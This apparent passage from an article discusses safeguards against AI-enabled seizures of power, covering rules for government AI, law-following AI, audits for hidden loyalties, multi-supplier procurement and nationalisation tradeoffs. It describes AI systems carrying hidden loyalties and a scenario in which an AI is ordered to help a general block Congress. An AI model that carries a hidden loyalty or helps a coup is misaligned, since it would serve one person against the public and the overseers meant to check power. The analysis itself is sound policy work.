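Rules on how officials may use AI directly target the state. Forethought recommends that government AI should never serve a party's interests and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, a country could divide its drones among several commanders and leave no way for one office to take over all of them. A head of government who controls parliament could repeal such rules. Forethought accepts this but argues that some protections would be hard for one person to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup if they don't see an easy opportunity. Repealing a rule also takes time and alerts people that something may be wrong.

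Developers could train AI to put the law above its operator's orders, but Davidson illustrates how difficult this can be in another article in Forethought's newsletter. In his scenario, a general who commands an automated force tells its AI that foreign spies have taken over the government, and orders it to secure Washington, block Congress's communications and disperse protesters. The AI could recognize that the order looks like a coup, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the general, with little time and perhaps no way to check his claim.

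Cotra wants the AI that companies use internally to follow the same rule, with controls that stop a chief executive from secretly retraining it. The rule would work fairly well against company leaders, who can't rewrite the law, but less well against rulers, who often can. AI that followed the law would refuse to help a president ignore an election result, but it might help him stay in power if parliament had legally cancelled the election. In an autocracy, it might enforce laws against criticizing the government more reliably than human police do. Tests also suggest that current models help more readily when a request looks like ordinary administration.

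Audits would be the main protection against hidden loyalties. Forethought wants independent teams to inspect models, their training data and training code, and wants security rules that apply to senior executives too. This requires a government that can force a company to give inspectors access, and inspectors who are nearly as skilled as the company's staff. The same inspectors may have no access to a secret military system, and the president can dismiss them if they work for him, so parliament would need its own auditors.

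A government could also buy AI for its army and other critical systems from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty in its systems, independently of the others. With one supplier, the chance that the whole army is compromised is 10%. With three, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least part of the army is compromised rises to 27%. The army would therefore need to be able to contain an attack by a third of its own machines. The chances wouldn't be independent if all three suppliers had built their systems on the same model, or if a president put pressure on all three at once.

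Giving legislatures and courts access to the best AI could help them keep up with the executive. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar suggests that several branches of government should have it. A parliamentary committee could use AI to read thousands of defence contracts and find that one person's office had gained control of several weapons programmes. A court could use it to check a ministry's claim that a programme needed to be secret. These uses would strengthen horizontal accountability, but courts would still have no armed force of their own to enforce their rulings. The committee would also need an AI supplier that the president couldn't order to cut off its access.

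Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Rival companies and governments could then defend themselves with AI as good as the leading company's. But criminals could also get a model that can find security flaws. Forethought recommends sharing such abilities with several independent organisations, which would reduce this danger. Someone would have to choose the organisations, though, and a president who did so could leave out the opposition.

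None of these safeguards constrains a ruler who already controls the courts and parliament. Forethought designed its recommendations mainly for democracies. Other countries could try to keep an autocracy from taking the lead in AI by protecting their models from theft and limiting the autocracy's access to chips. They might also speed up their own AI development and rush AI into their armies, which would increase the danger of a coup at home. Parrack argues in Forethought's newsletter that the United States has room to slow its research because it would keep its advantage in computing power.

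### One government in control of AI

A government could take over all advanced AI development to prevent a company from seizing power. A single national project would be easier to guard against spies, and it wouldn't have to release models early to beat competitors. But it would remove the rival AI systems that could resist whoever ran the project, and officials would control both the most capable AI and the police. Forethought advises against centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and says that any such project needs protection against coups from the start.

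If nationalisation eliminated every route led only by company leaders, it would remove 8 percentage points of risk by nonplus's estimates. It would still increase total risk if it raised the risk from heads of government by more than about half, from 15 points to over 23. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter, but supporters of nationalisation need to explain why that increase would be smaller than 8 points.

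Keeping several private companies also creates a risk. Cotra points out that companies in a close race have less time to make sure their AI is safe, so more competition could reduce the danger from one company but make people more likely to lose control of AI altogether.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has proposed a third option. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some kind of oversight by several democratically elected governments. If the US and French governments both had to approve the use of a model, a president who wanted to misuse it would need the help of a foreign leader who answers to different voters. But the arrangement could be slow in an emergency, and the country with the data centres could stop asking for approval.

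Amodei said such an arrangement would take years to build. *Obsolete* counters that he is already building the technology without anyone having voted for it, and that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether it wants AI that can replace people.
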